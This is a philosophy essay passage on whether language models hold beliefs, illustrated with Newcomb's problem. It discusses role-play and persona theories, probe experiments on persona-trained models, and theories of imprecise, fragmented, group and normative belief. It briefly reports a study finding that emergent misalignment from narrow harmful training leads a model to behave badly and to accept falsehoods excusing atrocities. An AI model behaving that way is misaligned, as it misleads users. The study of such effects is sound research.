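Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, propose describing chatbots as playing characters, so that we can use words like "believes" without attributing to the network human traits it lacks. Berger and Dung compare this to theatre, where we can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he believed Polonius was Claudius, without attributing the mistake to the actor. But an actor also has beliefs of his own, whereas Shanahan and his co-authors hold that all of a model's behaviour is role-play. At any point the model is simulating a range of characters that fit the text so far,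 and each new token narrows the range. In the case of the boxes, this range is much like the probabilities of the author types. On this view, a model that defends both sides has not contradicted itself, because the one-boxer and the two-boxer are different roles and the model holds neither opinion.

Shanahan later qualified this view in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), which allows more literal talk of belief as developers give agents ways to consult the external world. An agent can't observe whether one-boxing is rational, so such access would help with R only indirectly.

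*Fictionalism about Personas* also denies that the network has the character's beliefs, but it drops the idea of simulation and treats personas as fictional characters that the model generates. A novelist can write a one-boxer and a two-boxer into the same chapter, and each has beliefs only within the story.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue instead that it is plausible that some characters really have beliefs. They start from interpretationism and take efficient prediction as the test of whether something has a mind. They compare a chatbot with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard, and they conclude that the queen has no mind of her own. Callum can predict the queen's next move by keeping track of what she wants, which might suggest that she has a mind,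 but an explanation that mentions only the two players predicts the moves equally well. That explanation also covers the moment when Roberta does something absurdly out of character and Callum stops the game to object.

They think a chatbot's character differs because there is no player behind it. The network has no coherent psychology of its own, and several copies of it, or even different models, may produce successive replies in one conversation. On this account, the character's beliefs are still a real pattern in the conversation. The character isn't merely the user's projection, as Wilson the volleyball is the castaway's in the film *Cast Away*. Two people who couldn't confer would have no reason to make the same predictions about Wilson, but they could test predictions about a chatbot's character against its replies and revise them in the same direction.

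So a model that defends one-boxing in one conversation and two-boxing in another could produce two characters with opposite beliefs about R. If the position changes within one conversation, whether the character is still the same one would depend on how the change happened. Keeling and Street say that a character can change gradually and remain the same character, so a one-boxer who was persuaded over twenty exchanges could have changed its mind. If a user's instruction causes a sudden and radical shift, a new character may have replaced the old one. Keeling and Street also say that characters a model could produce but hasn't yet are only potential minds. A base model that has learned to imitate both author types would therefore contain no believer in R until a conversation produced one.

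Keeling and Street concede that when a user writes "You are a pirate", the instruction and the model's training to predict text may explain the result as well as any psychology does. This raises a problem for many of these characters, since "You are a one-boxer" is hardly a richer description. If a model defends either side as soon as someone asks, we can predict its behavior better by assuming that it argues for whichever side the user names than by positing a series of separate minds, because the first assumption also predicts when the model will switch sides. Keeling and Street deny the queen a mind for the same reason. Their case is stronger for a character that has a view of the boxes without being told to, applies it to new problems, and keeps it when the user pushes back.

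In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers sets aside whether any of this is real belief and defines a *quasi-belief* as a state that a system has if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer. Interpretationists propose this as a theory of belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define a new term. He argues that the bearer of these quasi-beliefs is a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than the abstract model or a particular machine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* illustrates this with an online shopping cart, which is real and persists between visits even though many computers around the world maintain it. Two conversations would contain two quasi-agents, which could have opposite quasi-beliefs about R without either being inconsistent. If the speaker in one conversation kept changing sides, there might be no quasi-belief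 about R at all.

It takes little for a system to have a quasi-belief. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, could count as having a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. He thinks we will eventually have to decide whether a model's state is a belief or only a quasi-belief. The difference matters for R. The historian's imitations don't reveal that she has no view, but her conduct elsewhere could, whereas a chatbot's character may have no conduct elsewhere.

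Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest a separate agent for each conversation, but they give it beliefs rather than quasi-beliefs. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, "Simon", apparently Simon Goldstein, adds that much talk of personas and role-play comes from a misguided search for a single set of beliefs for the whole model. On this view, the one-boxer and the two-boxer would disagree as two people do, and it would be a mistake to ask for the model's credence in R. If both positions appear in the same conversation, a single agent has either changed its mind or pretended to hold at least one of them.

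An agent that lasts only for a conversation can still pretend during it. Chalmers distinguishes between a system that merely plays a role and one that *realises* it, so that the persona's outlook becomes the system's own. Researchers can look for this difference when a persona's opinions are known to be false.

### Role-played beliefs under a truth probe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave language models the personas of ten historical people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented period types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims the persona would have accepted, such as Darwin's belief that an invisible "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They compared these with 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected, such as that the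 Sun orbits the Earth. Since every claim in both sets is false, any difference in how a model treats them should reflect the persona's opinions.

The researchers mainly used Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, and repeated key tests on the smaller Qwen 3 8B. They created the personas in several ways:

- by describing the character in an instruction to the model;
- by supplying up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life;
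- by training the model further on 300 answers in character;
- by a more thorough method called Open Character Training, in which the model learns to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's outlook, and then trains on the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, they also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general.

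To see what a model treated as true, researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activity for 800 true and 800 false statements. They scaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. Training on 300 in-character answers made Llama adopt the right identity 98% of the time, but it raised the reading for the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements that the persona would also have accepted had a reading of 0.86. Open Character Training raised the readings for the persona's false beliefs by about 0.12 more than those for matched false claims. Emergent misalignment had a larger effect, raising the readings for falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

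Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a model would stand by a claim. They wrote the claim into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama. The last row covers different claims, many of them about atrocities, crimes and conspiracy theories.

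| Training | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|
| 300 in-character answers | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

When challenged, the lightly trained models maintained true claims from the persona's era 64.9% of the time, so they weren't retracting every claim that was challenged. They could also retract a claim while staying in the role. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues quote, the model's Darwin says that the aether pervades all of space. When challenged, he admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty.

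This retreat is weaker evidence than it looks, because the real Darwin might have given the same answer. The persona instruction describes him as modest and ready to acknowledge uncertainty, so the model may have backed down to stay in character. The probe helps because it doesn't depend on what the character says. The two measures also agree to some extent. Models trained on in-character answers stood by about 7% of claims with a probe reading one standard deviation below average, and 27% of those with a reading one standard deviation above it. But Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than to belief.

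On the most natural reading of the results, a model lightly trained to play Darwin comes close to pretence in Nichols and Stich's sense. It produces the character's opinions while something else in it still marks them as mostly false. Open Character Training seems to weaken this separation. After it, Llama was 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths that the persona could not have known.

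For R, the experiment mainly shows that a fluent defence of one-boxing in character is poor evidence that the model has come to treat one-boxing as rational. It doesn't show that the model treats one-boxing as irrational, or has any view of it. The aether claim was false and the model had presumably learned so, which meant the persona's opinion could differ from the model's own. The researchers told the system that wrote the claims to leave out anything "debatable even today", so they didn't test any claim like R.

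A version of the experiment for R could use two personas in place of a known truth. Researchers would train one copy of a model as a one-boxer and another as a two-boxer, then compare how far each training run moved the probe's reading for R from its starting value. If neither run moved it much, the training would have changed little besides what the model said. The starting value would be as ambiguous as any other probe reading for R.

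The challenge would need rewording too. "Many experts disagree" is a bad objection to a well-established fact, but many experts do disagree with R, so a sensible believer might become less confident on hearing it. It would be fairer to ask about a related case, such as the smoking lesion, after the role-play has ended. A one-boxing character should answer consistently while the role lasts, because a good imitation would. If the model kept reasoning the same way afterwards, it would no longer be confining the conclusion to the role.

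Encouragingly, the study also found that a probe trained to distinguish claims the persona would accept from those it would reject was right 95.2% of the time, and that its direction in the model's internal activity was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. So a model can represent "Darwin would say this" separately from whatever the truth probe detects. Research on R similarly needs to distinguish "a one-boxer would say this" from "this is so".

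### Keeping a character's belief apart from reality

Models also separate a character's belief from reality in much simpler texts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models pairs of sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order, and had them complete "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". With a few worked examples in the prompt, three base models with 7 to 14 billion weights gave the right colour at least 90% of the time.

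To find out how, the researchers searched for small parts of a model's internal state that controlled the answer. They copied a part from the model's processing of one text into its processing of another and checked whether the answer changed. They found two mechanisms.

The *value slot* holds the colour, but doesn't determine whether the colour is a belief or a fact. The researchers identified the slot using questions about Anna's belief, but changing it altered answers about reality 87% to 95% as effectively as it altered answers about her belief. The *router* acts at the question and selects whether the model gives Anna's colour or the real one. When the researchers copied the router from a text about a different object in a different colour, the model switched from Anna's colour to the real one, or the reverse, in every case. It never gave the colour from the other text, so the copied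 router carried a point of view but no colour. Belief and reality have separate routers. Removing the belief router from one of the models, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its correct answers about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero.

Models can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. In another test, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the models' answers about her belief changed about 99% of the time. This is a small case of the problem at the start of this section, because the model has to reach a conclusion on someone else's behalf. The inferred belief used much of the same slot as a belief stated in the text.

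These results give some support to the comparison with pretence. However, Nichols and Stich describe a separate workspace for pretend premises, whereas these models put the value into a common slot and separate it only when a question selects a point of view. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, extend the finding to fiction, hypothetical cases and the past. A router trained on one of these contexts also controlled the others, much better than a random part of the internal state did. In another task, a rule determined who should receive an object of each colour, and different parts of the internal state controlled the colour the model reported and the recipient it inferred. So a model can report one thing and reason from another, including when it speaks in a character's voice.

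Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states are beliefs. R raises a further difficulty, because the narrator always states the cup's real colour. "Reality" in this experiment therefore means what the narrator says, which is one more point of view in the text. A similar prompt about the boxes could read, "Anna believes that one-boxing is rational. In reality, two-boxing is rational." A model that completed "In fact, the rational choice is to take" with "both" would only be following the narrator.

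The more informative prompt would leave out the second sentence. The text would then contain only Anna's opinion, so the model would have to complete "in fact" from either her opinion or its training. If the answer changed with Anna's opinion or with a forum heading, "in fact" would just be introducing another author's view. An answer that stayed the same despite these changes would be better evidence of a view that doesn't belong to any character, though it could still be the majority's opinion rather than the model's own.

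## Whether a divided population can form one state of mind

Suppose that simulated believers do have beliefs, and that a model simulates two believers, a one-boxer with a credence of 0.95 in R and a two-boxer with a credence of 0.05. When nothing in the text indicates which of them is speaking, the model produces the one-boxer with probability 0.4 and the two-boxer with probability 0.6. This leaves open whether the model as a whole thinks anything about R and, if so, what it thinks.

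People can be divided too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no opinions. A single subject might average the two credences, hold both at once, switch between them, or combine them as a committee combines its members' votes.

### Averaging the believers

The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41. Anyone can calculate this without having a credence of 0.41, so for the model to have that credence, the number would also have to guide what it does. In the earlier betting test, a person who hedges takes one box as long as the clear box holds less than $980,000 times her credence in R. With a credence of 0.41, she would switch to both boxes at $401,800. The two-boxer would switch at $49,000 and the one-boxer at $931,000, so a switch at $401,800 would be evidence of an opinion that neither believer has.

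The average also has consequences that both believers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) points out that averaging can link two propositions even if everyone in the group considers them independent. Suppose the one-boxer gives the claim that free will is compatible with determinism a probability of 0.7, the two-boxer gives it 0.2, and both think it has no bearing on the boxes. The average for the claim is 0.40, and the average for the claim and R together is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.272. A subject with these averaged credences who became certain of the claim would have to raise her credence in R from 0.41 to 0.272 ÷ 0.40, or 0.68, which both believers would consider a mistake.

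It wouldn't be a mistake if the question were which type of author is speaking. If authors of each type accept the claim about free will at those rates, an author who accepts it is probably a one-boxer, and a predictor should expect more support for R. The averaged numbers therefore work better as a forecast about authors than as an opinion about the boxes.

### Holding both credences at once

Many philosophers deny that a credence has to be a single number. Someone who has seen a coin land heads about 50 times in 100 tosses has good evidence for a credence of 0.5 in heads. Someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias has no reason to favour heads or tails, but also has no evidence for 0.5 in particular. An *imprecise credence* represents this kind of ignorance with a set of probabilities, such as all those from 0 to 1.

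For R, the set would contain 0.05 and 0.95, and on some accounts every value in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes such a set as a mental committee. Each member has precise credences about everything, and together the members represent the subject's beliefs. James Joyce proposed this interpretation and credited it to Elga. The members of this committee would agree about arithmetic and the payoffs, but not about whether R is more likely than not.

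An imprecise subject differs from one who is exactly balanced between two options. With $401,800 in the clear box, the subject with a credence of 0.41 is indifferent, and another thousand dollars would make her take both boxes. The imprecise subject also has no preference at that amount, but adding a thousand dollars wouldn't change that, because one member of the committee would still favour taking a single box.

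The committee also needs a rule about who belongs to it. On Joyce's interpretation, the members' opinions are those that the subject's evidence allows. A base model can imitate a flat-earther, but that doesn't make its opinion about the shape of the Earth imprecise. To have an imprecise credence in R, the subject would need to judge both believers' opinions to be reasonable responses to the arguments, and it can imitate the believers without making that judgement. The weights on the opinions play no part, so populations split 40:60 and 1:99 would give the same set.

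Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that it is irrational to have imprecise credences at all. Since nobody can settle a bet on R, suppose instead that the two members give rain probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95. A bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

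Anyone who accepts both bet A and bet B is certain to gain $5. But one member values bet A at $13.75 and the other at −$8.75, and these values are reversed for bet B. If the subject may follow either member each time, she may refuse both bets and give up a certain $5. A subject with a precise credence would never refuse both, because at least one of them always has a positive expected value.

Several critics reply that she could follow a stricter rule and choose the option whose worst expected value is highest. By this rule she would refuse either bet on its own. But if she knows that both are coming, she can work out that she would accept B after accepting A, since $5 is better than a worst expected value of −$8.75, and that she would refuse B after refusing A. Her first choice is then between $5 and nothing, so she accepts A.

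Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that this reply requires the subject to predict her own later choice, which people with imprecise credences typically can't do. A person betting on a coin she knows is fair wavers only over a ticket that costs exactly 50 cents and pays $1 for heads. If her credence in rain on some distant date ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, she might buy a 51-cent ticket on rain and refuse a 50-cent one five minutes later, although she has learned nothing in between. Mahtani allows that a rule about making plans and keeping to them might still explain why the subject wouldn't refuse both bets.

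This dispute is about whether a rational subject would have imprecise credences. A model could have them and be irrational, so the more serious difficulty in the model's case is still explaining what would make the two believers members of one committee.

### Different beliefs in different situations

In *Logic for Equivocators*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls that he once thought Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, the nearby railroad ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He never believed all three together, because his beliefs formed separate *fragments* that guided him in different situations. Once the fragments came together, he concluded that both the street and the railroad ran roughly northeast to southwest.

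Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, represent a divided mind with a table that lists situations and the information available to the subject in each. In one of their examples, a witness to a crime confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. The table records which belief goes with which task. Saying only that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he didn't would leave this out, since the same could be said of a witness who picked out beardless men and described a bearded one to the artist. It would also be wrong to call her highly uncertain about the beard, because she doesn't hesitate in either task. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo give each situation its own credences.

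A model could be fragmented about R if, for example, it had a credence of 0.95 whenever a user asked for advice and 0.05 whenever it wrote decision-making software. For this to be one divided mind, the model's credence would have to depend on the situation in a regular way, and the model would need goals for its credences to serve. We might also expect some pressure to reconcile the two credences when one task required both, as happened with Lewis.

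Elga and Rayo acknowledge that if the situations are too narrow, the table will just list what the subject does without explaining it. This is a serious problem for a base model. Its table would need a separate row for every kind of page, such as pages with a forum heading or seminar handouts, so it would amount to a catalogue of the authors the model can imitate.

Random sampling makes the problem worse. Two conversations can start with the same prompt and end up on opposite sides because the sampling program drew a different first word in each. Before that word, the two situations were identical, so the table had no difference to record. One could count the first word as part of the situation, but then the one-boxer's belief comes out because the one-boxer has already started to speak.

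### A group with a view of its own

We often attribute opinions to courts, companies and committees. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups really are agents, with beliefs and aims that guide what the group does. If the two believers voted, the two-boxer, with 60% of the vote, would win every disagreement, so the group's view would be the two-boxer's. The group's view would be less obvious in a more varied population.

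Suppose everyone agrees that R is true if and only if two premises are true. The first is that the rational act is the one that would be the best news, and the second is that taking one box would be the best news. One-boxers, who make up 40% of the population, accept both. Half the two-boxers reject the first premise because they think only an act's effects matter. The other half accept the first but reject the second, because they think a chooser who already knows which way she leans learns nothing more from her act.

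| Share of the population | The best news is the right standard | One box is the best news | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30% | No | Yes | No |
| 30% | Yes | No | No |
| Majority view | Yes (70%) | Yes (70%) | No (60%) |

A majority accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects R, the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. The same opinions could produce a group that believes R, if it votes on the premises, or one that rejects R and gives up a premise, if it votes on R.

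List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a voting procedure will sometimes give an incomplete or inconsistent set of answers if it accepts whatever consistent set of opinions each member holds, counts the members equally, and settles every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that proposition.

A group agent therefore needs both a procedure and members who go along with the result. A judge who voted against a ruling still treats it as the court's ruling, whereas a simulated one-boxer just argues for one box. The formula for predicting text combines the author types only by combining the probabilities of their words. The result is a forecast of one author's next sentence, which commits nobody to anything. A pollster could likewise predict how a thousand strangers would vote on R without turning them into an agent.

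### Moderate confidence and alternating certainty

The amount in the clear box can help distinguish these possibilities. The table assumes that each believer hedges as described earlier. It also includes a system that randomly picks one of the two believers for each conversation.

| | $20,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $950,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise credence of 0.41 | One box | One box | Both | Both |
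| Imprecise credence | One box | Unsettled | Unsettled | Both |
| Fragmented mind | One box | Depends on the situation | Depends on the situation | Both |
| Group that votes on each choice | One box | Both | Both | Both |
| Believer drawn at random | One box in every conversation | One box in 40% of conversations | One box in 40% of conversations | Both in every conversation |

A subject with a steady credence of 0.41 has moderate confidence and makes the same choice in similar cases. The system that draws a believer for each conversation has certainty, or near certainty, that alternates between views. With $300,000 in the clear box, it takes one box in some conversations and both in others, and would defend either choice with conviction.

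Asking the same question in many separate conversations can't distinguish moderate confidence from alternating certainty. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the term "self-consistency" for the share of answers that match the most common one. Suppose a subject with a credence of 0.41 in R must answer "yes" or "no", and says "yes" 41% of the time. If each simulated believer also says "yes" with a probability equal to its credence, the alternating system says "yes" 41% of the time too. Both have a self-consistency of about 0.59 in the long run. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the conversations are independent and any given sequence of answers is as probable from one as from the other.

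*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) makes the same point as the earlier comparison between waverers and two camps, using a coin. One agent thinks the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another thinks it always lands on the same side, and that there is a two-thirds chance that side is heads. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, and the second gives it 1 in 3. Starting a new conversation hides this difference because it is like picking up a new coin. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) applies this idea to machine learning and finds clear differences between methods when it scores predictions ten at a time.

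*JUCAL* (2026) deals with a similar ambiguity in ensembles, where engineers train several networks and average their predictions. The average is the same whether every network is undecided or each is certain and they split evenly. Engineers can tell these cases apart by looking at each network's output, but simulated believers inside a single network don't have separate outputs.

One could instead ask several questions about the boxes in the same conversation, where the same believer should answer each one. But a first "yes" in the text may make a second "yes" more likely, whatever produced the first. A person who isn't sure might also repeat her first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent.

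A better test would be to ask for one decision per conversation and vary the amount in the clear box, as in the table. With moderate confidence, the choices should switch once, at about $401,800. With alternating certainty, the rate of one-boxing should fall to 40% at about $49,000 and to zero at about $931,000. If the choosers follow whichever theory they find more likely, without hedging, the amount makes no difference. They should then take both boxes every time with moderate confidence and 60% of the time with alternating certainty.

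Asking for a number should also help, since the steady subject should say about 41% each time and the alternating system either 95% or 5%. But stated numbers can be poor evidence. In *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026), models judged which stories were similar while playing 31 personas. On average, the consistency of their repeated answers correlated with accuracy at 0.42, while their stated confidence correlated at only 0.07. So repeated sampling is useful for finding likely errors, but it can't identify the state of mind behind divided answers.

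*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) suggests a way to learn more from a model's stated confidence. It compared how much the confidence varied across different solutions to a question with how much it varied when the model reassessed the same solution. The variation across solutions was noticeably larger. For R, alternating certainty would produce figures near 95% after one line of argument and near 5% after another, with little change when the model reassessed the same argument.

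Post-trained models pose the opposite problem, because their answers may hardly vary. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) posed survey questions to a model in various personas, 50 times for each pairing of persona and question. In 57 of 100 pairings, all 50 answers were the same. In another test, the model was supposed to give one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, but it gave the same answer in all 200 calls. A model that always recommends both boxes might therefore be certain, slightly in favour, or reporting the more common view in a divided population. Varying the payoffs would help here too, since a convinced two-boxer would keep recommending both boxes even if the clear box held very little.

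### What the weights are about

Suppose the test reveals a clean switch at $401,800. The average of 0.41 that produces it is a credence in R only if the weights of 0.4 and 0.6 express the subject's view of the boxes, for instance her probability that each believer reasons correctly. But in the example the weights were the probabilities that each believer is speaking, so the forum heading would raise the average to about 0.82.

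Naming the speaker is one way to test what the weights are about. If a page names a well-known one-boxer as its author, the weight on the one-boxer goes to nearly 1, and the average goes to nearly 0.95. Someone undecided about the boxes would still be undecided after reading the name, but if a model's weights concern only who is speaking, naming the author leaves no such indecision.

The test is harder to apply to a post-trained model, because the speaker is already the assistant when the model answers a question. If its recommendations still vary between conversations, the model may be unsure whether to take one box or both. But training may also have left it with several possible assistants, some of them one-boxers, and the probabilities of its answers would then still reflect uncertainty about who is speaking. An experimenter could describe the assistant in more detail without mentioning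 decision theory, for example as cautious or fond of puzzles. If that changed how often the model recommended one box, at least part of the variation would come from uncertainty about which assistant was answering.

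## Stating what others accept and accepting it oneself

Suppose a model recommends taking both boxes in every conversation, however an experimenter describes the assistant. It might still only be reporting a standard that other people hold. R is a claim about what one ought to do, and people often make such claims correctly without being guided by them, as when an atheist lectures on what canon law requires. Philosophers have tried to work out what separates such speakers from people who accept the rules, mostly with examples from morality and law.

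### Using the words of a norm

R. M. Hare argued in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that the main function of "ought" is to guide action. Someone who tells a friend that she ought to call on the neighbours is, roughly, telling her to do it. But Hare also described an *inverted-commas* use, in which the same sentence means only that some group has a standard requiring the visit. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's philosophy, quotes his explanation of how this use develops. People's standards become so settled that people apply them more and more as descriptions, until the standards are "ossified" and no longer guide anyone.

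H. L. A. Hart drew a related distinction in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A visitor who takes an *external point of view* on traffic may notice that cars stop at red lights. To her, a red light is a sign that cars will stop, as dark clouds are a sign of rain. The drivers, who take an *internal point of view*, treat the light as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't. The visitor could also report that the drivers accept a rule, without accepting it herself.

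Many statements about law don't fit well as either reports of what others accept or expressions of what the speaker accepts. Carpentier notes in *Legal Statements* that lawyers, judges and academics routinely use the language of duties and rights. A lawyer may tell a client that he has a duty under a law she thinks is wicked, and she isn't just reporting what judges believe. Joseph Raz called such statements *detached*, and compared them to advice between friends. A meat-eater who tells a vegetarian friend, "You shouldn't eat that salad, it has bacon in it," speaks from her friend's point of view without sharing it. She can still be wrong, for instance if the bacon is soya.

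McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, contrasts detached statements with committed ones, whose speakers convey that they accept the point of view they speak from. He analyses a detached statement as a norm with wide scope, which usually means that the "ought" governs a whole conditional. For example, a friend ought to see to it that, if she is a vegetarian, she doesn't eat the salad. She could comply by leaving the salad or by giving up vegetarianism.

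The sentence "A rational agent takes both boxes" could be any of these.

| Kind of statement | What the speaker means | What would make it wrong | Could she add "but I'd take only one"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted commas | Taking both meets a standard that certain people hold | They hold a different standard | Yes |
| External | Two-boxers accept a rule that requires taking both | They don't accept it | Yes |
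| Detached | By causal decision theory, one should take both | The theory recommends something else here | Yes |
| Committed | One should take both | One-boxing is the rational choice | Only by admitting to a lapse |

A base model differs somewhat from each of these speakers. It learns much as Hart's visitor does, from regularities in what people write, but the visitor describes the drivers, whereas the model produces what the drivers themselves would say. If it completes "a rational agent takes" with "both boxes", it produces what a committed two-boxer would say. Someone who knows how the model works could use this output to make an external statement, such as "people who write pages like this usually recommend both boxes", but that statement would be the person's, not the model's.

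A post-trained model can come much closer to Raz's case. If a user says she is a causal decision theorist and asks what she should do, "Take both boxes" is good advice from her point of view. The model can give it without any view of R if it can work out what her theory recommends. If she asks what to do without mentioning a theory, the same answer is harder to interpret. Listeners normally assume that someone who says "should" accepts the standard behind it, unless the speaker or setting indicates otherwise. A model may give no such indication even if it gives that answer only because training favoured the more common one.

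Hare later discussed how a setting can cancel a speaker's commitment. Nobody thinks that an actor who says "it is raining" believes it. According to *Logic Fact and representation*, Hare had heard that actors who find a real fire backstage must shout an agreed word other than "Fire!", in case the audience takes "Fire!" for part of the play. A base model has nothing like the agreed word, because authors of every type write "seriously" and "speaking for myself". When a base model produces these phrases, it is predicting them just as it predicts the rest of the text.

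### What it takes to accept a norm

On the *cognitivist* view, R states something true or false, and accepting R is believing it, so the committed speaker believes what the detached speaker only describes. Allan Gibbard rejected this view in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). On his view, *norm-expressivism*, someone who calls an act rational is expressing acceptance of norms that permit it, not stating a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* describes these norms as rules that sort actions into forbidden, permitted and required.

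Most judgements about what is rational depend on facts as well as norms, so Gibbard represents them with pairs, each combining a way the world might be with a system of norms. Suppose someone doesn't know whether the predictor is right 99% of the time or only 50%, and is considering the evidential and causal norms. That gives four pairs. At 50%, even the evidential norm favours taking both boxes, with an expected $501,000 against $500,000 for taking one. So the judgement that one-boxing is rational in this game rules out every pair except the evidential norm with the 99% predictor. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy is fixed at 99%, so R rules out the causal norm.

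The pairs also explain how R can appear in an argument whose speaker doesn't accept R. A two-boxer can agree that *if* one-boxing is rational, then so is giving up smoking in the lesion case, without accepting one-boxing herself. She rules out combinations in which one-boxing is rational and giving up smoking isn't. Anyone who also accepts R is left only with norms that favour giving up smoking, so the conclusion follows.

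*Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) restates a later version of the view, in which normative beliefs are states of planning. To think that Darwin's theory is warranted for us but wasn't for Hume is, roughly, to plan to believe it given our evidence but not given Hume's. On this version, accepting R would be something like planning to take one box if one faces the choice. Gibbard is willing to call such a state a belief, so his dispute with cognitivists is about what kind of state it is.

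On Gibbard's 1990 account, to accept a norm is to be in whatever state leads a person both to avow it in open discussion and to be governed by it. Sinnott-Armstrong (1993), in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, objects to both parts. His philosophy students often avow extreme libertarianism just to see whether they can defend it consistently. And he could believe that he is morally required to report his gambling income, yet feel no motivation to do so if he was sure nobody would catch him. Requiring governance would mean that he doesn't accept the norm about reporting income, while treating avowal as enough would mean that the students accept libertarianism, and would leave nothing distinctively expressivist in the account.

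Language models can avow almost anything, so the students are a useful warning about them. On Gibbard's account, a model that accepted R would have to be governed by it as well as defend it, for example when choosing between the boxes. Even that might not be enough, because Gibbard distinguishes a norm of rationality from a personal commitment, such as one person's rule against drinking alcohol. She needn't think that people who drink are irrational, because she also accepts higher-order norms that permit them to live by a different rule. Developers could likewise train an agent to take one box as a fixed policy. To accept R, as one-boxers do, the agent would also have to treat two-boxing as a mistake when others do it.

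Sinnott-Armstrong objects that the higher-order norms might themselves be personal commitments, which would require still higher norms, without end. He also points out that a judgement could both express acceptance of a norm and state a fact. On this mixed view, accepting R would require both a belief and the motivation that goes with it.

### How sure one is and how much it matters

A cognitivist can treat a credence of 0.4 in R as an ordinary degree of belief, but it is less clear what an expressivist could take it to be. An expressivist could put weights on the norms, say 0.4 on the evidential and 0.6 on the causal, but would then have to explain what the weights measure. They can't be the weights that a text predictor uses, because those measure how likely the author is to accept each norm.

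Smith argues in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (first published in 2002) that expressivists have no good answer. A judgement about what one should do can vary in *certitude* (how confident one is), *importance* (how much one thinks is at stake) and *robustness* (how well one's confidence survives new information). Desires vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can represent robustness, but then strength has to represent both certitude and importance.

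Suppose someone is 60% sure that evidential reasoning is right. In the usual problem, that reasoning makes taking both boxes a mistake costing $979,000. If the opaque box could hold only $2,000, the mistake would cost $960. Her confidence is the same in both cases, but the stakes are about a thousand times smaller in the second. If she has only a desire to take one box, a weaker desire in the second case could mean either less confidence or lower stakes. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Metaethical Implications*, apply the objection to Gibbard's later view too, because it is doubtful that plans come in degrees.

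Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, replies that certitude can be confidence about what an improved version of oneself would want, perhaps one who is very clever and fully informed. Lenman is quite sure that his improved self would want him to stop smoking, but has no idea whether it would want him to marry. Importance is the strength of the improved self's wish. A credence of 0.4 in R would then be 40% confidence that one's improved self would favour taking one box, combined with a desire to follow that self's advice.

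On this account, a credence in R is partly a prediction of someone's opinion, and language models do something similar. A model might well estimate what an ideally informed and clever author would say about the boxes. To have a credence in R, it would also need to want to follow that author's advice, and training on text gives a base model no obvious reason to want this. MacAskill and colleagues object that the account leaves out the deepest uncertainty, since someone could be certain what her improved self would choose and still wonder whether that choice was right. That seems a serious problem for R, because well-informed and clever people already disagree about it.

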